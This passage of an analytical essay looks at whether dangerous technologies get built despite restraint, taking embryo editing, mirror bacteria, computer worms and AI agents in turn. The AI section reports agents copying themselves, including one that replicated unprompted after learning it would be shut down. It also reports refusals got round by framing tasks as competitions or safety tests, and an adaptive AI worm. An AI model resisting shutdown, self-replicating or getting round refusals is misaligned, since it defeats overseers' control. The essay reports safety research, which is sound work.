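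David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had signed Berg's letter in 1974, co-chaired the Hong Kong summit where He Jiankui presented the work. Baltimore told him that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and he lost the leadership of his company. China then made the offence explicit in its amended criminal code, in force since March 2021. The code covers "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos", as quoted in BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*, and allows up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

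No one is known to have repeated the experiment. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness but did not get official approval, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). The paper also cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui is free and still does gene-editing research, without government support. He says the three children are healthy, but no independent doctor has confirmed this.

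### Companies that say so openly

In 2025 several American start-ups began openly pursuing embryo editing. The first to announce a plan for gene-edited babies was called Manhattan Project. Its co-founder, Cathy Tie, told NPR (2025) that she wanted the company to do the work openly and "with good intentions". This resembles the excuse that a less scrupulous competitor would otherwise get there first. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which was still testing its method on cells in September.

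In the United States, the obstacle is a paragraph that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for a decade. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Another start-up, Preventive, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that with enough money someone could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

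Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy think understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade". Both estimates could be right, because Berry estimated how soon someone could do it and the societies estimated how soon anyone could know it was safe. In May 2025 the societies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. ISCT (2025), one of the three, cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of patients who would benefit and the absence of ethical agreement. The three societies repeated the call that November in response to the companies, and *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) renewed it the following August.

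Meanwhile the technique has improved. Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that a Columbia University team had used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, on early human embryos. The team found none of the extensive damage that CRISPR had caused in the team's 2020 experiment, when the repair failed in about half the embryos. But most of the embryos were still mosaics, with the edit in some cells and not in others. Nobody can check every cell of an embryo without destroying it, so a clinic could not rule out mosaicism in an embryo before implanting it.

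None of the Columbia embryos was meant for a pregnancy, but Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that the work may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academic laboratories (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). A company that screens embryos for IVF patients will support the next stage of the research.

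Governments have mostly moved the other way. In July 2026 Japan's parliament made implanting an edited embryo punishable by up to ten years in prison, though basic research remains legal, according to Jiji Press' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). In 2024 South Africa's health research ethics council issued guidelines that seemed to encourage heritable editing. It withdrew that section in 2025 after protests and has begun a public consultation.

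### Who would want it

Almost every couple at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disorder can avoid it by having a clinic test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only those whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders which estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. India may have as many as 200 couples certain to pass on one inherited blood disease, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell disease, but American investors have other customers in mind.

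Berry drew the commercial conclusion on a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Many parents might pay for a taller or cleverer child, but those traits depend on hundreds or thousands of genes. Dieter Egli, who led the Columbia work, guesses that editing could change perhaps three to five genes in one embryo. So for now, editing might work only for uses that have few customers.

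That could change if some parents bought enhancements. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that others would then follow reluctantly to avoid putting their own children at a disadvantage. Competition would spread the practice much as Dafoe says it spreads other technologies. It would spread slowly, though, because it would take about twenty years to see whether an edited child had any advantage.

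### One violation and general use

The first gene-edited babies were born six years and four months after the CRISPR paper, despite a prohibition and near-universal disapproval, so people who believe the argument were right that someone would do it once. But this did not make the practice normal, as sceptics can point out: the tools have improved in the eight years since, and no wave of such births has followed.

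Bans and professional disgrace can do a good deal to hold back an industry even when they fail to stop one determined scientist. A single violation takes a few skilled people and some months of secrecy, but general use needs paying patients, trained staff, investors and results that other doctors can inspect, and nobody can hide all of that from a government. He Jiankui considered founding a company for "genetic medical tourism", and a consultant lined up investors to hear about it, but he withdrew before the meeting. Suppliers can also refuse to let their technology be used. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, forbids its licensees to use it for heritable changes.

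The others' determination to refrain is easy to underrate. Nobody has counted the teams able to attempt this, but suppose there have been a thousand since 2012. One known violation in fourteen years would then mean that each team had about a 1 in 14,000 chance per year of going ahead. Few professions keep any rule that well. Yet if that rate continued for another thirty years, the chance of at least one more violation would be about 88%. A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain, and open commercial interest may have raised it since.

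With edited babies, that level of restraint is enough. The physical risk fell on three children, and it can spread only if they have children. Someone with one edited copy of a gene passes it on to half their children on average, so if each carrier has two children, the expected number of carriers stays the same in each generation. Undark reports that experts warn an edit would be hard to remove from the population. This is true, because removing it would mean controlling who has children. But an edit would take a very long time to become common unless it gave carriers a large advantage or clinics kept creating more carriers.

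China took 13 months to convict He Jiankui and more than two years to bring its new criminal law into force. During that time the number of edited children rose from two to three. A self-replicating machine or organism could have spread around the world in that time, and imprisoning its maker would not recall the copies. Even one violation in fourteen years could be too many for mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

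## Mirror bacteria

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and nobody yet knows how. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues asked that nobody ever make one. Several of the 38 signers had once hoped to do so. The group spoke up at least ten years before it expected anyone to succeed, whereas Berg's group in 1974 paused experiments that some laboratories could already do. Mirror bacteria are therefore a rare test of restraint that begins before the technology is feasible.

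### Why handedness matters

A left glove and a right glove have the same parts, but the left one won't fit the right hand however you turn it. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property chemists call chirality, or handedness. Life mostly uses one form of each, and nobody knows why. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars.

A bacterium with every molecule replaced by its mirror image should work as well as the original, as long as it has food it can use. This makes mirror bacteria more plausible than grey goo, which had no working original to copy. Evolution can't produce them, because it proceeds in small steps and a cell would have to reverse all its molecules at once. So if mirror bacteria ever exist on Earth, someone will almost certainly have built them.

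The danger is that the immune system may not recognise mirror bacteria. Immune molecules bind to molecules on an invader by fitting their shape, and a reversed shape may not fit. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Then he considered how other cells must detect and take hold of an invader before the body makes antibodies. The proteins those cells use also have a handedness. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies either.

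Small numbers of ordinary bacteria get through the skin, lungs and gut all the time, and the immune system kills them. Mirror bacteria that got through might keep multiplying. They would not need special adaptation to their host, so the same strain might infect people, other animals and plants.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues think there are enough nutrients with no handedness for them to grow in the wild. They might not have to grow fast. Suppose viruses and predators cause half the deaths in a stable population of ordinary bacteria. A mirror version that escaped both would increase as long as it reproduced more than half as fast as the original.

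Designers could make the bacteria depend on a substance found only in the laboratory. But mutation or human error could defeat this safeguard, and somebody else could remove it once the strain existed. Few existing antibiotics would work, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every wild animal and plant.

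### How the would-be builders changed their minds

People had seen the danger long before. In 1992, when chemists made the first mirror-image protein, two others wrote to *Science* that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (quoted in *Opening remarks* to a workshop, Smith 2025). The organism seemed so remote that biologists did little about it. Some even saw its separateness as an advantage. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system that would not affect other life, though Church later signed the warning.

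In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria, which they hoped could manufacture new drugs. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. Glass also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. That year the foundation awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

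The doubts came from people outside the effort to build a mirror cell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks and paid Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to look into biosecurity questions, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists he trusted, and they could not find one. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared one of the 2019 grants. They failed to disprove the claim, and Glass, who had spent much of twenty years on synthetic cells, said the arguments made him feel ill.

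The inquiry began with a funder already looking for catastrophes, which might have biased it towards finding one. But the synthetic biologists who joined it had reasons to want the opposite result, because they stood to lose a project they had found exciting.

### What they asked for

Sixteen of the authors belonged to national academies and two had won Nobel Prizes, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. They worked in nine countries, including China and the United States. Along with the article, they released a 299-page technical report on feasibility and risks. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, though they could not say that a disaster was likely.

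They wanted governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders to refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine.

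The signers aimed these proposals at the argument's premise that there are many possible builders. They wanted anyone trying to make mirror bacteria to face several "scientifically challenging, expensive, and time-consuming steps". If such measures work, few actors will be able to make the bacteria, even if some never accept the warning.

### Two years of meetings

Scientists, officials and ethicists have since discussed the warning at Asilomar, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in Manchester and at the US National Academies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts hundreds of people who agree that safeguards are needed. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. In its March 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory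 Board called for international action, such as a global forum, to define "red lines".

In February 2026, Chinese and American policy organisations agreed in a joint statement that nobody should ever create mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is preparing recommendations for governments. One of its four co-chairs, Chenli Liu, heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and signed the 2024 warning.

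All of this is advice or voluntary policy. In July, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) were still urging American policymakers to begin work on legislation and treaties because both take so long, in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND. A second RAND report, summarised in August by Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), found no concerted effort to govern the field. The funders' refusals probably matter most for now, since a project this expensive needs a wealthy backer, but they do not bind a government or a billionaire who disagrees.

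It is unclear whether anyone is still trying to build mirror bacteria. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the signers believe nobody is now pursuing them, while Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Both could be right if those laboratories have dropped the goal or have not begun work on it.

### The case against stopping now

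Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, is the best-known critic of early restrictions. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argued that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. His group took nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which nobody has fully described. Biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

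Zhu fears that restrictions would hold back medical progress considerably. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and provoke a milder immune response, which makes them attractive as drugs, and dozens are in development. He thinks banning such research now would be like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, making a similar appeal: "we should not restrict research too early".

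These objections apply only partly to the 2024 proposals, which would not restrict most mirror chemistry. The main dispute is over the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror version, because she thinks it would then be fairly easy to get to a mirror organism. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and says he is still years away. He expects it to speed up the search for drugs and stresses that it would be very far from a living cell.

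Other critics question the danger itself. Bacteria carry sugar chains called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA, so the immune system might detect a whole mirror bacterium better than tests on mirror proteins suggest. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, ranked the threat to humanity at "about position 382 on my list". Esvelt replies that the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would be worst, and that nobody has seriously weakened the claim that one could be catastrophic. In *Microbial Primer* (2026), Vaughn Cooper, another signer, and Jolien Sweere suggest learning more safely by studying how well ordinary bacteria grow when given mirror nutrients. These bacteria face the same mismatch as mirror bacteria would in the wild, so researchers don't need to make a mirror organism.

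Zhu argues that rules can wait until somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build and there would still be time to write them. Kalra and colleagues think such step-by-step regulation offers little protection, since there are few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late to contain the first successful experiment. Zhu may be right about the science, but his plan also depends on governments acting in that time, and they may be as slow as China was after He Jiankui's experiment.

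Some proposals are compromises between a ban and a single checkpoint. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes a series of points at which scientists would stop and reconsider. A handout for the National Academies workshop took the same approach and placed its earliest suggested barrier at making an ordinary ribosome from scratch. A barrier that early would give the most protection but would also block the largest amount of useful research.

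### Would anyone gain by building one?

Most people in this debate accept that mirror bacteria are possible in principle but disagree about when they could be built. Researchers cited in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimate that it would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives ten to fifty years and quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

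The reward for building mirror bacteria is much smaller than for building a nuclear bomb or most commercial inventions. WHO sees few benefits from the whole organism beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. Mirror bacteria might produce drugs cheaply, but chemists can already make mirror molecules without them and may be able to meet medical needs that way. A drug company therefore has little reason to build the whole organism.

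It does have reason to pay for many of the earlier ones. The UN board warns that progress on mirror components could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to build, and so widen the range of people who might try. If, purely for illustration, the cost started at $500 million and halved every five years, it would be about $31 million after twenty years and $8 million after thirty. At $8 million, a rich eccentric or a well-funded laboratory could afford the project even if it made no commercial sense.

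Kalra and colleagues name three kinds of people who might go ahead: those who reject the warning, those who think they can control the organism, and those who want a weapon. Such a weapon could infect its owner's own population and crops, but the Soviet programme shows that a state can spend decades on germs of doubtful military use. The people who reject the warning may be the greater worry, because they could build a mirror bacterium with good intentions. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and the wide spread of expert opinion makes it worse.

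Rivalry supports the argument less for mirror bacteria than it usually does. A country may be safer if it builds nuclear weapons after its enemy does, but a second mirror bacterium would protect nobody from the first. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to promise never to build one, even if it suspects that others are trying. Governments could still start a race if they mistook each other's defensive research for a weapons programme, which is why the 2024 signers wanted such research to be open and international.

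### When anyone could judge it

The fact that no mirror bacteria exist yet is not evidence that restraint works, because nobody has been able to build one. The biologists who gave up trying to build them made a real sacrifice, but abandoning a project at least ten years from success is easier than abandoning one that is almost finished, as Los Alamos showed.

Restraint will have clearly failed if someone makes a mirror cell that reproduces, even if the cell never leaves the laboratory. A complete mirror genome, or a funded project openly aimed at a living mirror cell, would be an earlier sign of failure. By about 2030, it should be clear whether the United States, China and other scientific powers have turned the recommendations into law, and whether funders are still refusing to support such work.

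It will take longer to tell whether restraint has succeeded, because it can't be tested until some teams are able to build a mirror bacterium. On the estimate of ten to thirty years, the first such teams would appear between about 2034 and 2054. If each team then had a 1 in 14,000 chance per year of going ahead, the illustrative figure for embryo editing, the chance that at least one of twenty teams would build a mirror bacterium within fifty years would be about 7%. With a thousand teams, it would be 97%.

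## Software that copies itself, from worms to AI agents

One person with a computer and a network connection can write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, in a few weeks. A mirror bacterium, by comparison, might take decades and half a billion dollars to make. Inspectors also can't check every laptop. The someone-will-build-it argument should therefore hold more strongly for software than for anything else, and so far it has. People have been writing self-copying programs for almost as long as networks have existed, and have lost control of them several times, though never permanently so far.

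### From Creeper to NotPetya

The first self-copying programs were experiments by people who worked on the networks. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American research company BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on the forerunner of the internet and displayed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that left copies behind, then wrote a second program, Reaper, to delete them. Later in the decade John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, built worms that used idle office computers at night. One night a copy became corrupted, and in the morning staff found about a hundred crashed machines. Shoch and Hupp stopped the worm with a command they had built in for that purpose.

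Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on 2 November 1988 with no command to stop it. He meant it to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until the machines were unusable. The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

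The appeals court that upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing the 1988 internet worm said his goal was to show how poor network security was. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. The US government paid for a permanent emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and many countries later copied it.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 17 major worms released from 1999 to 2017. The infection counts below come from that paper, except the one for the Morris worm.

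| Worm | Year | Machines infected | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | about 6,000 | a graduate student |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | about 50 million | an individual |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | more than 75,000 | probably an individual |
| Sasser | 2004 | 500,000 to 1 million | an individual |
| Conficker | 2008 | about 10 million | a criminal group |
| WannaCry | 2017 | about 230,000 | North Korea |
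| NotPetya | 2017 | about 670,000 | Russia |

Thirteen of the 17 came out between 1999 and 2004, when an amateur could still write one. ILOVEYOU took one person an estimated two weeks. The number of people capable of writing one explains much of this. A small survey for the same study estimated that there were 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers and about a million less skilled hobbyists. If only 10,000 people could release a serious worm, and each had the same 1 in 14,000 chance per year of going ahead as the teams in the embryo-editing illustration, somebody would still release one in about half of all years.

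### An agent told to destroy humanity

When building costs almost nothing, the builder's gain can be as small as a joke.

At the end of March 2023, a developer released Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's language models pursue a goal through many steps, such as searching the web and writing files. Within about a week, an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested, tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter until Twitter suspended the account.

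ChaosGPT harmed nobody and could not copy itself. It was probably a stunt, and its maker may have felt free to try it because it was obviously incapable, so it doesn't show that the same person would have launched a competent version. But it is hard to think of a goal that more people would object to, and someone tried it after about a week. No plan can rely on nobody ever giving an agent a terrible instruction, because someone already has.

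### How defenders contained the worms

A worm spreads if each copy infects, on average, more than one other machine before somebody removes it, and dies out if the average is below one. Suppose each copy would infect four machines if every machine were vulnerable. Once three-quarters of the machines have the patch (the software update that fixes the flaw), the average falls to one and the worm stops growing.

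This is why worms have been contained much more successfully than the record on restraint would lead us to expect. Unlike restraint, which fails when a single builder goes ahead, containment can succeed even if a quarter of the world's computers remain unprotected.

Microsoft began issuing regular patches in 2003 in response to worms, and in 2004 it turned on updates by default in Windows XP. The share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5% to 90%. Email filters stopped most of the worms that travelled as attachments. The average effort needed to write malicious software rose from about one month of work in 2000 to ten months in 2018. After 2009 the only major worms on Halstead and Righetti's list are WannaCry and NotPetya, and both used attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The leak restored some of the capability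 that improved security had taken away from amateurs.

Defenders contained the two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, only after they had done harm. Microsoft had fixed the flaw both worms used months before they struck, but many organisations had not installed the fix. WannaCry stopped after seven hours largely by luck, because its code contained an accidental kill switch that a researcher triggered. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, much of it perhaps unintended, and that worse versions of the two worms could have done about $100 billion. Containment that late would not help against a machine whose first escape was fatal.

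All these worms also had a fixed set of ways to break in. Once defenders had closed the holes a worm used, it could not look for others.

### Four abilities

An AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools that let it act on a computer, might look for others. It would also be much harder to copy than an ordinary worm, because the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, fill very large files and need powerful hardware. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divided the job into four abilities:

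- obtaining the weights;
- getting computing power to run them on;
- installing a working copy there;
- persisting when people try to remove it.

For the most capable models, obtaining the weights may be the hardest part of replication, because developers keep them on guarded servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent running on one would not need to steal them. The post *Personality self-replicators* describes another shortcut, in which some agents could copy only their instructions and memory, which are small files, and keep using a model that a company hosts. Such an agent would be easy to move, but the company could cut off its access to the model.

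Black and colleagues found that no model they tested could complete the whole process of copying itself. The AI Security Institute reported that models were good at getting computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least some of the time in most of the task families. The tests measured each ability separately, so they could not show how one agent would perform when it had to use them all in sequence.

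Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested a whole sequence, though an easier one. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that agents running open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba made live copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. In a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues told 32 systems to copy themselves and gave each ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded seven times. One model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded three times.

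These agents started with their own weights on disk and valid login details for the target machine, so the experiments mainly tested whether they could install a copy of themselves. The results are still informative because OpenAI and Google had reported that their stronger models could do only a few of the necessary steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests failed to bring out what the models could do. They also saw that an agent working on something else sometimes copied itself without being asked after learning that people intended to shut it down.

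*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) called the larger Fudan study weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously and RepliBench weak evidence that they can't. That is a reasonable reading of two studies from early 2025, but other researchers had gone further by the time the review appeared.

### Agents that break in first

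In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could both break into a machine and copy a model onto it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The researchers gave each target machine one deliberate weakness and told agents to get in, copy a model across and start it running. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%.

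Both models installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it completed the task in only 15% of all runs, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. Refusals are weak protection, though, because describing the task as a competition or a safety test often got round them, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

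The trend may matter more than either figure. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6 came out only nine months later. A small Qwen model copied itself in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, and it could run on a single graphics processor rented for one or two dollars an hour. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave this model one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the chain.

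A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that chose its own method of attack for each machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security flaws. On average it took over 23 machines and copied itself to 20, and the longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. It used an open-weight model running on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have switched it off, and each new infection cost the attacker nothing. It also used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model was trained.

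Both experiments needed at least some machines with powerful graphics processors. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported Anthropic's attempts to do without them. Anthropic split a model across 15 Android television boxes, and it ran slowly. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). In a simulated network of eight devices, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026.

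In a side result, the researchers found that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up the model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. This is similar to von Neumann's point that a change in a machine's description passes to its offspring.

The people who built these replicators all wanted to warn others about them. The argument rarely mentions this motive, but it was enough to lead groups in Shanghai, Berkeley, Toronto and San Francisco to build them within two years. Guan and colleagues withheld their worm and left details out of their paper, while Palisade published its experimental code. If such code is dangerous, Palisade has made the decision for both groups, as in the unilateralist's curse.

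### What the tests leave open

All of these tests were easier than the real world. Palisade's targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and the agents were told where to find the targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that Anthropic removed some security steps from its tests. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the ..." He objected that Anthropic's machines required no password and that its agents had orders to spread.

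Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model doing this on real household devices. The complaint about orders is weaker, because a person can order a program to spread, as Morris did with his worm and as a criminal would. There is little evidence that agents decide to replicate on their own. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025, according to Air and colleagues, and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who thinks human attackers are the more immediate worry.

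Hardware is a firmer obstacle. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and sending that much data across a monitored network is conspicuous. Few machines on the internet have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent could break into is probably the main bottleneck. Agents, like older worms, keep spreading only if each copy produces more than one successor before somebody removes it. An agent that succeeds in a third of its attempts needs more than three attempts in that time. In Palisade's tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded only 6% of the time at the third machine in a chain, so it would need about 17 attempts.

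An agent may be able to copy itself many times before anyone detects it. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Copies would spread more slowly across home devices, doubling every few days by Zhou and Freeman's estimate, but hardly anybody monitors a television box. If the number doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in two months, provided there were enough vulnerable devices.

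The greatest uncertainty is whether patching would still work against an adaptive worm. Suppose that for any given flaw, 90% of machines have the patch. A worm that depends on one flaw can enter 10% of machines, while a worm that can use any of ten flaws can enter about 65%, if the missing patches are scattered at random. If each copy would infect four machines when none were patched, the first worm averages 0.4 new infections per copy and dies out, while the second averages 2.6 and spreads. The real gap is probably smaller, because a neglected machine tends to lack many patches at once. Still, an adaptive worm could spread through a network patched well enough to stop any older worm.

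Defenders can adapt too. Guan and colleagues suggest dividing networks into isolated parts, watching for the unusual activity a running model causes, and adapting their own worm to find and fix flaws. These measures would help most in companies with security staff. None of the tests measured the fourth ability, persistence, against people trying hard to remove the copies, so nobody knows how long an AI worm would last once defenders noticed it.

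Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents were told to assume that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop attack tools as powerful as those behind WannaCry. The study had only about twenty respondents. It covered worms that can't change after release, so it may understate the danger from adaptive ones. Most respondents thought the risk would be lower if trusted defenders could use a new model for four months before anyone could download it. Defenders already get this kind of head start because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but several respondents doubted four months would be enough.

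## Self-improving AI and the 2026 attempt to slow it

Companies that build self-improving AI expect to profit from it, whereas the people who built self-replicating agents wanted to warn others about them. Few inventors have stood to make so much money. Yet in September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked the industry, including his own firm, to slow down, and several heads of rival firms joined him. Nobody knows yet how this will end, so it is a fairer test of the argument than the Manhattan Project or He Jiankui's experiment, which people cite because they already know the outcome.

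### The loop and what could stall it

To make a better model, researchers have to think of changes, write the code, test it on expensive chips and decide which results to believe. If the current model does some of this work, the next model arrives sooner. That model can do a larger share of the work, so its successor may arrive sooner still. Good's intelligence explosion is this process when the models do all the work without people.

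The loop speeds up only if AI increases the speed of research by more than the work needed for each further improvement grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes twelve months to produce a new generation of models. Each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before, and each improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the last. The next generation then takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months, and the one after it about 7.7. On paper, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If each improvement takes 1.8 times as much work instead, the next generation takes 14.4 months and the loop slows, even though AI helps more each time.

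The work AI can't speed up will also limit how fast it can improve itself. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and left the other 20% untouched, the whole job would go only five times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already seen its effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June 2026 the company's model Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that engineers were shipping eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic warned that this overstated the gain in productivity.

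Code review may be one of the easier bottlenecks to remove, since AI can review code too, but limited computing power is harder to overcome. A training run that occupies a data centre for two months still takes two months even if an AI designed it in an afternoon, and a thousand automated researchers would compete for the same chips. Research judgement, the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing, would then matter more than it does now.

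### How far it has gone

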